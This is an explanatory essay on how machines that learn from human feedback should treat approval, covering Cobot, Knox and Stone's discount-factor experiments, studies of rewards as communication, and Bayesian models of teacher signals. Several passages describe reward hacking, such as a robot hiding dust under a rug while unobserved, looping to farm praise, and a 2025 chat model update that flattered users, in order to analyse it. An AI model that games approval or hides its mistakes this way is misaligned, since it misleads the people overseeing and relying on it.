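# Should a machine that learns from people aim to please them, and how could that be measured?

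## Teachers, signals and objectives

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods in which a machine adjusts its behaviour according to how people react to it, for example by pressing a button, rating an answer, correcting a mistake or demonstrating the right move. In the 2000s and early 2010s, researchers taught simulated characters, Tetris programs and physical robots this way. Companies later used a version of these methods to turn language models into chat assistants.

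The methods are attractive because people can often judge what they cannot specify. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on the subject, points out that almost anyone can tell which of two poems is better, though few can write a masterpiece, and that people can recognise a helpful answer even if they cannot express "helpful" as a formula. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, adds the practical reason that a designer may ship one system to many people with different preferences and cannot foresee every situation in which they will use it.

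A designer who lets a machine learn from people's reactions has to decide what the machine should aim for. It could try to get more good reactions, to leave the person pleased, or to do what the person would want if they knew everything relevant, which may please them less.

### Some terms

The *teacher* is the person whose reactions the machine learns from, such as someone training a robot at home, a paid rater comparing two chatbot answers, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up. The *learner* is the machine. A *teaching signal* is anything the teacher does that the learner can use. *A social learning formalism for learners* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) includes button presses, demonstrations, spoken comments, eye gaze, facial expressions and recordings of brain activity in this class. Despite the name, a teaching signal need not follow a code that both sides know, and teachers may not be aware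 of every signal they give.

Most of the other terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. At each step the learner is in some *state* and takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and a *reward* is a number that scores what it just did. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the reward is positive while the room stays near the target, and a policy might be "on below 70°F, otherwise off".

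In the textbook case, a programmer writes the rule that determines reward. A person can give the reward instead, which makes it one more teaching signal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), trainers had two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. They did not know these values, only that pressing faster made the feedback stronger.

Actions have consequences later on, so the designer must also fix how much a later reward is worth next to an immediate one. The *discount factor*, written γ, does this. It lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value. The learner then tries to make the discounted total, its *return*, as large as it can:

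return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Researchers call a learner with γ = 0 myopic, because only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. The length of a step matters too. Knox and Stone mention an earlier project with γ = 0.99 and steps of five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its value.

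A *utility function* also assigns numbers, higher being better, and it is easy to confuse with reward. Reward is something the learner receives. A utility function says how good an outcome or an action is, whether or not anyone sends a signal about it. In the simplest set-up that Cederborg and Oudeyer consider, the teacher has a utility function that gives a number to every combination of a state of the world and an action, with all future consequences taken into account. The learner never sees these numbers, yet they alone determine how well it has done. (The authors do not believe that real people carry such a function in their heads, and they drop the assumption once they reach real people in real rooms.)

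### How chat assistants learn from comparisons

A chat assistant begins as a language model trained on trillions of fragments of text to predict what comes next. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In Lambert's example, one answer explains the blue sky by the scattering of sunlight and the other is vague. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores is meant to predict which answer a rater would pick. The predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts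 the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Lambert notes that much of the "human" feedback now comes from other AI models, and that developers rely more and more on tasks whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mixture of reward signals used to train ChatGPT, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. People still supply part of the training material in 2026. Anthropic states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback, and OpenAI lists users and human trainers among the sources for GPT-5.6. The "teacher" of a chat assistant is therefore a crowd of raters and users,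 and the company's staff decide how much each signal counts.

### What the learner pursues and what the teacher judges

Knox and Stone divide teaching by reward into two steps. The designer first defines a *learning objective*, a quantity that depends on the teacher's rewards and that the learner will try to increase. The learner then gets better at increasing this quantity with experience. The teacher judges the final result by the *task objective*, which is what the teacher is trying to get done.

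Their example is a trainer who wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action that fits this goal and withholds reward for the rest. The task objective is that the robot reaches her. A natural learning objective is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of future reward. In some settings these two objectives conflict badly, even though they sound equivalent, because a robot that earns reward for moving about near the trainer can lose future reward by reaching her.

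The designer can't simply give the learner the task objective, because only the teacher has it. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* illustrates this with Tetris. One trainer may want the program to clear as many lines as possible, while another may want it to stack as many blocks as possible to the far right, and nothing in the game determines which objective a trainer has. Apart from any prior programming, the learner has only the history of its own states and actions and the rewards that came with them, so the designer has to build its objective from those.

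A learner's performance can be judged by how well it maximizes its learning objective and by how well the resulting behaviour serves the task. If the learner pursues its objective badly, a better algorithm or more training should help. But if it pursues the wrong objective well, a better algorithm will not help and may make things worse. Knox and Stone report many failures of this second kind. They also argue that the designer should do most of the adapting, by picking an objective that suits the way people actually give reward, because trainers may not manage to give reward in the way the algorithm requires, even after instruction and practice.

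The same gap appeared in a commercial product in 2025. In late April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. The updated model "aimed to please the user", partly by validating doubts and fuelling anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company blamed several changes acting together, so the clicks were probably not the whole cause, but users' approval had clearly been a poor guide to the product's quality.

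In the robot experiments, the person who gives the rewards is also supposed to judge the results, whereas with ChatGPT, users gave feedback by clicking and the company judged the results. A sceptic could therefore object that the company merely overruled its customers' taste. To answer that objection, we have to say what the users themselves wanted, and whether approving of an answer was the same as wanting it.

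### Dust under the rug

Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine a robot that cleans a flat. It can remove the dust or sweep it under the rug. Suppose it hides the dust while the owner is out. The owner comes home, sees a tidy room and presses the "good" button.

Whether the robot did well depends on what its owner wants. One owner wants a clean flat and would be annoyed to find the dust. Another has guests coming and wants the flat to look clean, so the dust under the rug may not matter. Both owners press the same button. An owner might also care, separately, about believing that the dust is gone. The paper's utility function can therefore depend on the actual state of the world, the robot's action, and the owner's own picture of the world.

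The designer of this robot has at least three candidate objectives.

The simplest objective is to collect approval, meaning as many presses of the "good" button and as few of the "bad" one as possible. A learner with this objective is a *signal maximizer*. It would hide the mess under the rug if nobody were watching, whichever of the two owners it worked for. Cederborg offers a test for designers who think they want such a machine, which is to ask how they would react if it hid a mistake to avoid a bad evaluation, or secretly made a mess to earn praise for cleaning it up. A designer who would call this a success does want a signal maximizer, while one who would call it a failure was using the button as a stand-in for something else.

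That other goal could be to **make the owner feel satisfied**. Felt satisfaction is the experience of being pleased, whether or not the belief behind it is true. It differs from approval because people do not press buttons exactly when they are pleased. An owner may be delighted and forget the button, or may press "good" out of kindness to encourage a robot that keeps failing. Cederborg and Oudeyer cite experiments in which human trainers rewarded bad results as encouragement. A robot that aims at satisfaction should count delight that the owner never signaled and discount rewards given out of kindness. This improves on maximizing the signal, but it doesn't help with the rug, because an owner who never lifts the rug stays pleased.

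The remaining candidate is to **do what the owner would want if informed**. Cederborg and Oudeyer call this the teacher's *informed preferences*. They imagine a version of the owner who has every fact and concept that the actual owner lacks and would consider relevant to the robot's choice. The robot should do what that version would judge best for the actual owner. If the owner wants a clean flat, the dust under the rug is one of those facts, and the robot should remove it. If the owner only wants the flat to be presentable for guests, the informed version may not mind the dust, and the robot can then leave it there. The same standard covers harms that the owner never thought to ask about, such as cleaning that keeps the neighbours awake.

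The closing phrase, "for the actual owner", matters because the informed version of the owner can have different needs from the actual one. Suppose the robot must decide whether to show the owner what is in a closed box. The actual owner might badly need to look, even though the informed version already knows what is inside.

No sensor can detect whether a machine has met this third objective. A program can count button presses and estimate from a face or a questionnaire whether someone is pleased, but the informed owner does not exist and so cannot answer questions. Cederborg and Oudeyer admit that their criterion is messy, but argue that a neat one only shifts the difficulty to judging whether the criterion was any good. A robot whose objective was only to minimize dust, for example, could burn the building down and still score perfectly. Their defence seems right as far as it goes, but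 it leaves the designer with an objective that is hard to meet and hard to check.

Three questions remain open. The first is whether a designer should aim at people's satisfaction at all, given how easily a cleaning robot can produce it by hiding dirt under a rug. The second is how to measure satisfaction from the clicks, ratings and return visits that a system usually receives. The third is whether a teacher's signals ever belong in the utility function itself. For the cleaning robot, the button seems to be only evidence of how well the work went, and the robot should gain no utility from causing a press. But a person who asks a machine to make them laugh wants the laugh itself.

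## Maximizing the teacher's rewards and punishments

The easiest learner to build treats a person's rewards like points in a video game and tries to maximize their discounted total. Standard algorithms already do this with rewards that a programmer has written down, so the designer only has to replace those with rewards and punishments that a person gives by pressing one of two keys. Researchers built several such systems from 2000 onwards. These systems are now mainly of historical interest, and most of them worked in a grid of squares, a simple game or a single chat room. But in such small settings, one can see exactly where maximizing the total reward differs from doing what the teacher wants.

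A person who gives rewards can get tired or bored, so the rewards may not follow the same rule throughout training, as a programmed reward does. Adding them up may also make no sense, because unlike a programmed reward, they weren't necessarily designed for it.

### Cobot and its silent users

An early trial took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users chat and type commands such as "hug" to act on one another. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes a program called Cobot that sat in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics (in four ways), remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. It could also start a "roll call" (in two ways), a local word game in which one person announces a sentiment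 and everyone who shares it joins in. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment.

Users wanted different things, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each one and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. This also kept the most eager trainers from deciding Cobot's behaviour for everyone else. According to Knox and Stone, Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, so a reward five actions ahead counted for about 17% of its full value.

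The experiment ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000, according to *Cobot*, an earlier paper on it by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues. In that time Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, so only about one action in twenty drew any response. Of the 254 users, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, and for most users the policy Cobot learned stayed close to random choice.

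A few people gave Cobot a lot of feedback. "User M" responded 594 times and liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them with a probability of 0.99. "User S" responded 69 times and preferred remarks on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for S chose those with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for each of nine actions if picked at random. When either user came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's tastes.

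So the learning worked, at least for the people who taught it, but Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Average reward is the usual measure of progress in reinforcement learning, and it should rise as the learner improves.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that tastes change. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a popular feature could become annoying. One user seems to have disliked roll calls mainly when Cobot kept repeating them. The second is that satisfied users give less feedback. Once Cobot behaved as M and S wished, they saw little need to reward each correct action or punish the occasional mistake, and both gave fewer rewards and punishments over time.

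The evidence for the second explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Cobot learned its policy for User M from M's rewards, so the match between the two doesn't show that M still enjoyed roll calls in October. But if M had come to hate them, we would expect punishments to accumulate, and they didn't. M may have been content or may have lost interest in training. The average reward would be the same in both cases, which is a good reason not to use it as a measure of success.

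The teacher's feedback is an even worse thing to maximize. If satisfied users go quiet, a learner that does its job well stops receiving rewards. An algorithm that treats silence as a reward of zero will also lower its estimate of the value of the behaviour that satisfied people. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a human learner who does better, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing in short, clear sentences. Later the mentor stops reading his work. If Allen had written clearly only to get praise, he would have stopped, but he goes on writing that way because he took the praise as information about good writing.

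### When going in circles pays better than arriving

A teacher's silence causes problems even for a learner that barely looks ahead. A learner that looks far ahead can have a different problem while the teacher is still responding to every step.

Suppose a teacher wants a robot to reach a goal. She gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step away. Reaching the goal ends the *episode*, meaning that the task is over and no further reward counts. This seems a sensible way to teach. Now put the robot one step from the goal. If it finishes, it collects +1 and nothing more. If it steps back, it loses 0.5, but then it can step forward again for +1, which puts it where it started, and it can repeat this forever. With discount factor γ, the two choices are worth

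finishing = 1

looping = −0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

Looping is worth more as soon as γ + γ² exceeds 1.5, which happens when γ is above about 0.82.

| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

The robot at γ = 0.99 isn't malfunctioning. It is pursuing the wrong objective well.

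Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*, a path that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Researchers had already encountered these loops in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Knox and Stone connected them to the way people teach. In two earlier experiments, one with Tetris and one with a simulated car, they found that 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment in total, and the remaining trainer had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines a game had given more reward than punishment. When most feedback is positive, at least one positive circuit is likely to exist.

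The teacher in the example could fix her rewards by giving a full −1 for each step back, which would make the loop worthless. A bonus for reaching the goal could also work, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be about 25 times as large as an ordinary reward, and at γ = 1 no bonus would be large enough. She would have to know all this, though, and apply it to every possible loop in the robot's world.

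### A learner that ignores the future

The designer can instead stop the learner from looking ahead. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, does this. It handles feedback in three stages.

1. It assigns each key press to what the learner was doing shortly before, because people need time to react. In Knox and Stone's grid experiments, the relevant window ran from 0.4 to 0.15 seconds before the press.
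2. It fits a model to these records. For any state and action, the model predicts how much reward the trainer would give.
3. In each state it takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

A TAMER learner ignores later rewards, so γ is 0. In the example above, when it is one step from the goal, it compares +1 with −0.5 and finishes.

We can describe this learner as maximizing reward without foresight, or as treating each reward as a judgement of the action just taken and doing whatever the trainer would approve of most. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour, so we can't infer from the learner's success which one is right about the trainer.

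Other designers had also tended to choose low values of γ for human rewards. Researchers seldom set γ below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but Knox and Stone found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9 in most earlier projects that used human rewards. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Positive circuits would explain why the low values had worked.

If a learner ignores the future, the trainer has to approve or disapprove of every kind of step, since the learner cannot judge a step by where it leads. A learner with foresight could in principle find its own way to the goal from a single reward given there, perhaps by a better route than the trainer knew.

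### Knox and Stone's six experiments

The first experiment used the "mountain car" task, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb one of them. Knox and Stone took models of 19 people's rewards from an earlier TAMER study and let a learning algorithm practise on each model for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 cars got the worst possible score because they never reached the top within the limit of 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, 18 did equally badly. Yet all 19 cars collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed cars, and all five were driving in circles.

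Those 19 people had trained a learner that ignored the future, and they might have rewarded one that planned ahead differently. So for the second experiment, Knox and Stone recruited live trainers online. Each taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Training ended after the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and kept the data from 42 people.

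Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006), even with only seven to ten people in each group. At every discount factor, trainers whose robots never arrived had given a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those whose robots arrived. Knox and Stone also searched the 42 reward models for circuits and found at least one in 35 of them.

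Trainers tried to adapt. With γ = 0 they all gave more reward than punishment, while with γ at 0.99 or 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. For most trainers this wasn't enough, and half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward overall still left a circuit in place.

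The third experiment still gave weight to distant rewards but changed what happened at the goal. When the robot arrived, it returned to the start and its later rewards still counted, so reaching the goal no longer cut it off from future praise. In the worked example, a robot that repeatedly walks the whole route earns +1 at every step, while one that loops near the goal averages +0.25. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 100 for the full route and about 25 for the loop.

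With 107 trainers, robots did about equally well at every discount factor (γ) below 1, and the highest rate of full success came at 0.99. Knox and Stone call this the first successful case of far-sighted learning from human reward. They then tested what the successful robots had learned. Of the 19 successful robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares tested off the usual route. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found a way round, compared with 1 of the 14 successful robots at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted robots seem to have learned something about where the goal was, while the others seem to have learned mainly a sequence of moves.

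This repair has limits. In a 30-square grid, a computer can recalculate the value of every square many times between steps, but in a larger world it has to concentrate on the places near the learner. The fourth experiment imposed that restriction on the grid robot, again at γ = 0.99, and the median time to the first arrival rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone again attribute this to generous trainers. Places the robot has not yet considered start with a value of zero, and praise soon raises the value of familiar places above that, so the robot stays around where it has already been.

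The fifth experiment returned to the 19 recorded car trainers but sent the car back to the start after each success. The change helped at every discount factor from 0.3 up and saved about 153 steps per episode at 0.99, but performance above 0.9 remained poor. The sixth experiment added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was. Far-sighted robots again did best when the task continued after each arrival and the computer could recalculate every square. When the pit or the goal ended the episode, robots with the weaker planner succeeded more often, probably because they were worse at finding the circuits.

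Knox and Stone concluded that designers of practical systems should make their learners short-sighted, and that researchers should work on far-sighted learners in continuing tasks. They also warned that a different interface, set of instructions or task might change the results. I trust the mechanism more than the particular numbers, because the circuits follow from arithmetic once people reward progress generously, but how often people do that has to be measured.

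### What people mean by a reward

Perhaps trainers create circuits because they never intended their rewards as something to collect. When parents give a toddler sweets for using the toilet, they may hope that the child will use it again to get more sweets. Or they may expect the child to conclude that using the toilet must be right because it pleased them so much. The first use of rewards, which psychologists had often assumed, is *reinforcement*, and the second is *communication*.

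In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues used positive circuits to distinguish two kinds of teacher. A teacher who thinks in incentives should avoid rewarding a learner for going in circles, while one who only marks moves as right or wrong has no reason to. They asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to walk along an L-shaped path to a house without entering the flowerbeds. The grid had nine squares, and each person judged 24 separate moves on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

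One circuit took six moves, along the path, back through the flowerbeds and out again to the start. People rated each move from −1 to +1. Their ratings for the whole circuit totaled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. Only one person's feedback looked like a scheme of incentives. Many people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. A second large group praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have earned praise indefinitely by pacing back and forth.

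*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), the longer report of this work by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, addresses several alternative explanations for the result. Of the 39 people, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, which suggests they realized that a dog would enjoy the circuit. In case mixing treats with words had made the scale confusing, 80 more people used either a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) or a purely verbal one. Circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 and 35 of 40, respectively.

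A more serious objection is that real teachers reward generously at first and then cut back. Two experiments followed a single dog over several "days" while its performance improved on a fixed schedule. After two perfect days, the six-move circuit still earned an average of +0.67. After seven, it earned +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. So people do cut back, and the incentive to misbehave on this circuit had almost disappeared by the end. Ho and colleagues reply that people were still rewarding the correct steps along the path, so other circuits could have remained rewarding, and that a teacher trying to remove circuits could have done it much faster. That seems fair, but the rewards did fade, much as they did among Cobot's users.

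The remaining objection is that people would change how they teach if they saw a dog exploiting them. In three experiments with 180 people each, participants used feedback to train learning programs and were told that their bonus depended on how well the program later did alone. Some programs maximized reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People reliably taught the second kind the whole task. The reward maximizers learned to stay on the path, where people praised them, and often failed to go into the house.

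In simulations, an artificial teacher that punished backward steps and gave rewards only at the front door could train every program, including the maximizers. The human teachers didn't teach that way, and they didn't reduce their rewards for correct steps any faster when a maximizer was exploiting them. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more reward to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at maximizing and among the hardest to train. The results were similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy instead of a cartoon dog.

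This is strong evidence about what people do unprompted, in a tiny world, with learners they know aren't real and rewards they can give without losing anything. It is less consistent with the behaviour of Knox and Stone's trainers, who did shift towards punishment when rewards backfired. A reasonable reading of both results is that people adjust how much praise they give without working out the loops their praise creates.

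People sometimes seem to use rewards to suggest what the learner should do next, rather than to judge what it has done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could use a mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could attach it to an object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it stood on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl on a shelf gave them nothing to praise, so they were presumably telling the robot what to pick up next. The researchers call this an *anticipatory reward*. The algorithm could not treat it as advice and credited it to whatever Sophie had just done.

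About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Some participants said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback, and Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage it. They also suggest that people may have concluded that punishment was useless because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

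In Sophie's kitchen, feedback became more frequent over the session, whereas Cobot's feedback declined. Thomaz and colleagues think people put in more effort once they saw that their rewards were working. The difference in setting probably matters too, since Sophie's teachers had one short task and were paid at the end, while Cobot's users were there to socialize. Seventeen of the 18 teachers succeeded, even though Sophie's algorithm was an ordinary reward maximizer. Its moderate discount factor of 0.75 may have protected it from the worst circuits. So maximizing human reward can work when the learner is too short-sighted, or too weak, to find where the rewards conflict with the task.

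### What the designer would call a success

A designer could accept all of this and still say that the machine's purpose is to collect reward. Cederborg's test, described earlier with the robot that hides its mistakes or makes a mess in order to clean it up, is a way to check whether the designer really believes that. Cederborg adds two more cases. If the teacher gives more praise than criticism and stops once the learner "is done learning", the learner can collect more reward by learning slowly. If the teacher is critical on average, the learner might do best by being so unpleasant to deal with that the teacher leaves. A designer who would count these as failures too has made a wrong assumption about what the button presses mean.

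The experiments contain close parallels to these cases, contrived as they sound. Cobot's most dedicated trainers gave less feedback as Cobot came to suit them, and under that condition a learner can collect more reward by learning slowly. The dog that circles through the flowerbeds gains more reward than it loses by going in and coming out again. It does on a small scale what the robot does when it makes a mess to earn praise for clearing it up. No one in these studies regarded the circling cars and pacing dogs as successes.

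Making the learner short-sighted removes the errors that come from adding up rewards over time, but not those that come from rewards based on a false belief. A short-sighted learner doesn't walk in circles and has no reason to learn slowly for the sake of later praise, but it can still learn to hide a mistake. If the owner looks in just as the cleaning robot drops the rug over the dust, and presses "good" thinking the dust is gone, TAMER will record that covering the dust earns a reward in that situation.

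Cederborg prefers to treat an evaluation as a comment on the learner's choice of action rather than as a reward to accumulate. Approval should then make that action more likely in that situation, and disapproval should make it less likely. Under this assumption, a harsh teacher gives the learner a lot of information about what to avoid, and the learner gains nothing by driving that teacher away.

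The training of chat assistants in 2025 and 2026 avoids some of these traps by design. An assistant that gets one score for a finished answer cannot go back and earn the same praise again, though a system that learned from the total reward over a long conversation could gain by drawing the conversation out. Since only the gap between two answers' scores matters, a rater who is generous to everything does no harm. Thumbs-up clicks, like those OpenAI used for the GPT-4o update it withdrew, lack this protection because each one praises a single answer and comes only from users who feel like clicking, much as Cobot's rewards did.

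## Reading signals as evidence of what the teacher wants

When a doctor presses on a patient's stomach and asks whether it hurts, she is trying to find out what is wrong, not to hear "no" as often as possible. A learner can likewise treat approval as evidence about what the teacher wants. To do so, it needs an *interpretation*, an assumption about how the teacher's signals depend on what the teacher wants and has seen.

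Cederborg argues that every algorithm that learns from people contains an interpretation, even if its designer never wrote one down. For example, a robot that learns by imitation might assume that people pursue their goals competently, apart from some random error. If it watches someone eat sweets in front of the television, it might conclude that the person's goal is damaged teeth, since that is a predictable result, and find a more efficient way to damage them. More data about the person's evenings would not correct this mistake, because it comes from the robot's assumption about how people pursue goals.

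Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed that a learner should treat the teacher's words, gestures, gaze and rewards all as observations, and keep an explicit model of the teacher, including what the teacher believes about the learner. They expected computation to be the main obstacle, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of layers of beliefs about beliefs.

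### The hidden wish and the signalling rule

Cederborg and Oudeyer start with an artificially easy world where the teacher and learner both see everything, then make it harder in seven steps. Their formalism has two unknowns.

- **u\*** is the teacher's utility function. The learner never sees it, but starts with a probability for each function that it might be.
- **Ω** (omega) is the process that produces the teacher's signals. It takes the current situation, the history of the interaction and the utility function, and yields a signal, possibly with some randomness. One teacher might demonstrate the right move 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. Another might score each action against the average of the learner's last six.

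The learner has to produce a policy, and the expected value of u\* under that policy measures its success.

In the first step, the learner knows Ω and has to work out u\*. In the second, it has to infer both. In the third, it can choose actions to gain information. In the fourth, the teacher no longer sees everything, so signals depend on what the teacher believes about the world. The remaining steps give the learner imperfect sensors, remove its knowledge of how common each kind of teacher is, and finally drop the assumption that a real person has a u\* at all.

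Bayes' rule shows how to learn about both unknowns from one signal. Call the candidate utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, and the candidate signalling rules Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on. Suppose that the teacher's wish and the teacher's way of signalling are independent at the start. After the signal f, the probability of a particular pair is

P(uₘ, Ωₙ | f) = P(uₘ) × P(Ωₙ) × P(f | uₘ, Ωₙ) / P(f)

P(f) is the sum of the numerator over all pairs, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Every term also depends on the situation and the history, which the notation leaves out.) To find the new probability of a wish, we add up the pairs that contain it:

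P(uₘ | f) = P(uₘ) × [P(Ω₁) P(f | uₘ, Ω₁) + P(Ω₂) P(f | uₘ, Ω₂) + …] / P(f)

The same addition over wishes gives the new probability of each signalling rule.

Cederborg and Oudeyer's printed formula for this step appears to count P(uₘ) twice, once outside the sum and once inside it, although their text describes the correct calculation. Suppose a learner gives one wish a probability of 0.8 and its only rival 0.2, and then receives a signal that is equally likely under both. The first probability should stay at 0.8, but the printed formula gives 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, so an uninformative signal would make the learner more confident. If all wishes start out equally likely, the extra factor cancels.

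### Why the robot should want to be watched

In the example of the cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug, the owner wants the flat either clean or merely presentable, and the robot initially gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If the owner sees the dust go under the rug, she approves with probability 0.1 when she wants a clean flat and 0.9 when she wants a presentable one. If she sees only the tidy result, she approves with probability 0.9 whichever she wants.

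| | Approval if she wants "clean" | Approval if she wants "presentable" | Overall chance of approval | Belief in "presentable" after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner watches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Owner does not watch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. When the owner is watching, the value is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. When she isn't watching, the two likelihoods are equal, so the belief doesn't change.

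A signal maximizer would rather sweep while the owner is out, because its chance of approval is then 0.9 instead of 0.5. A robot that wants to know what she wants should sweep while she is looking. Whether she then approves or disapproves, it can guess her wish correctly nine times out of ten, whereas an unwatched sweep leaves it guessing at even odds. Cederborg and Oudeyer draw the same conclusion, and add that a learner that suspects it has broken something should draw the teacher's attention to the damage to see how the teacher reacts. (Annoying her has a cost too, which this calculation ignores.)

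Often the robot won't know whether she was watching. If it puts the probability that she was at 0.5, her approval raises its belief in "presentable" to 0.64 and lowers its belief that she was watching to 0.36, since people who saw nothing are more likely to approve.

The result depends heavily on how the robot interprets approval. Suppose it wrongly assumes that the owner sees everything. If she approves without having watched, its belief in "presentable" rises to 0.9, and after three such approvals it exceeds 0.99. Although the robot aims to learn what she wants rather than to collect approval, it ends up confidently hiding dust that she wants gone.

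### Allowing for encouragement

A learner can also allow for teachers who praise a failing robot to encourage it. Suppose an action is as likely to be good as bad, and an ordinary teacher praises good actions with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.1. The probability that a praised action is good is then 0.9. If there is a 30% chance that the teacher is an encourager, who praises any action with probability 0.9, the chance of praise is still 0.9 for a good action but rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 for a bad one. The probability that a praised action is good falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.34), or about 0.73.

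Criticism remains strong evidence of a bad action, because encouragers seldom criticize. The probability that a criticized action is bad drops only from 0.9 to 0.87. A learner that suspects some praise is meant as encouragement should therefore give more weight to criticism than to praise.

The learner can also find out what kind of teacher it has. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that it could fail at a task whose goal it already knows. If the teacher praises an action that the learner knows to be bad, the probability that the teacher is an encourager rises from 0.30 to 0.79. The learner can then look for anything that accompanies this kind of praise, such as a tone of voice, and discount praise given in that tone when it learns a new task.

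Something similar works for other signals. Suppose 90% of a teacher's evaluations are right, and the other 10% are wrong because something blocked the teacher's view. The learner may still learn the task from these evaluations, then go back, identify the mistaken ones and find what they had in common. To tell whether a teacher rewards good performance or only improvement, the learner can repeat an action and see whether the praise stops. Cederborg and Oudeyer compare this to a robot that has to draw a map while working out its own location, using each estimate to improve the other. The learner must roughly understand some signal at the start, or it has nothing to improve from.

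### Policy shaping and the meaning of silence

Many existing algorithms amount to particular choices of Ω. *Policy shaping* assumes that the teacher judges the learner's choice of action and is right with a fixed probability C. Let Δ be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that an action has received in a given state. If good and bad are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

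P(the action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues set C to 0.7, so one net approval makes an action 70% likely to be good, two make it 84% likely and three 93%. The learner combines this probability with what it learns by trial and error.

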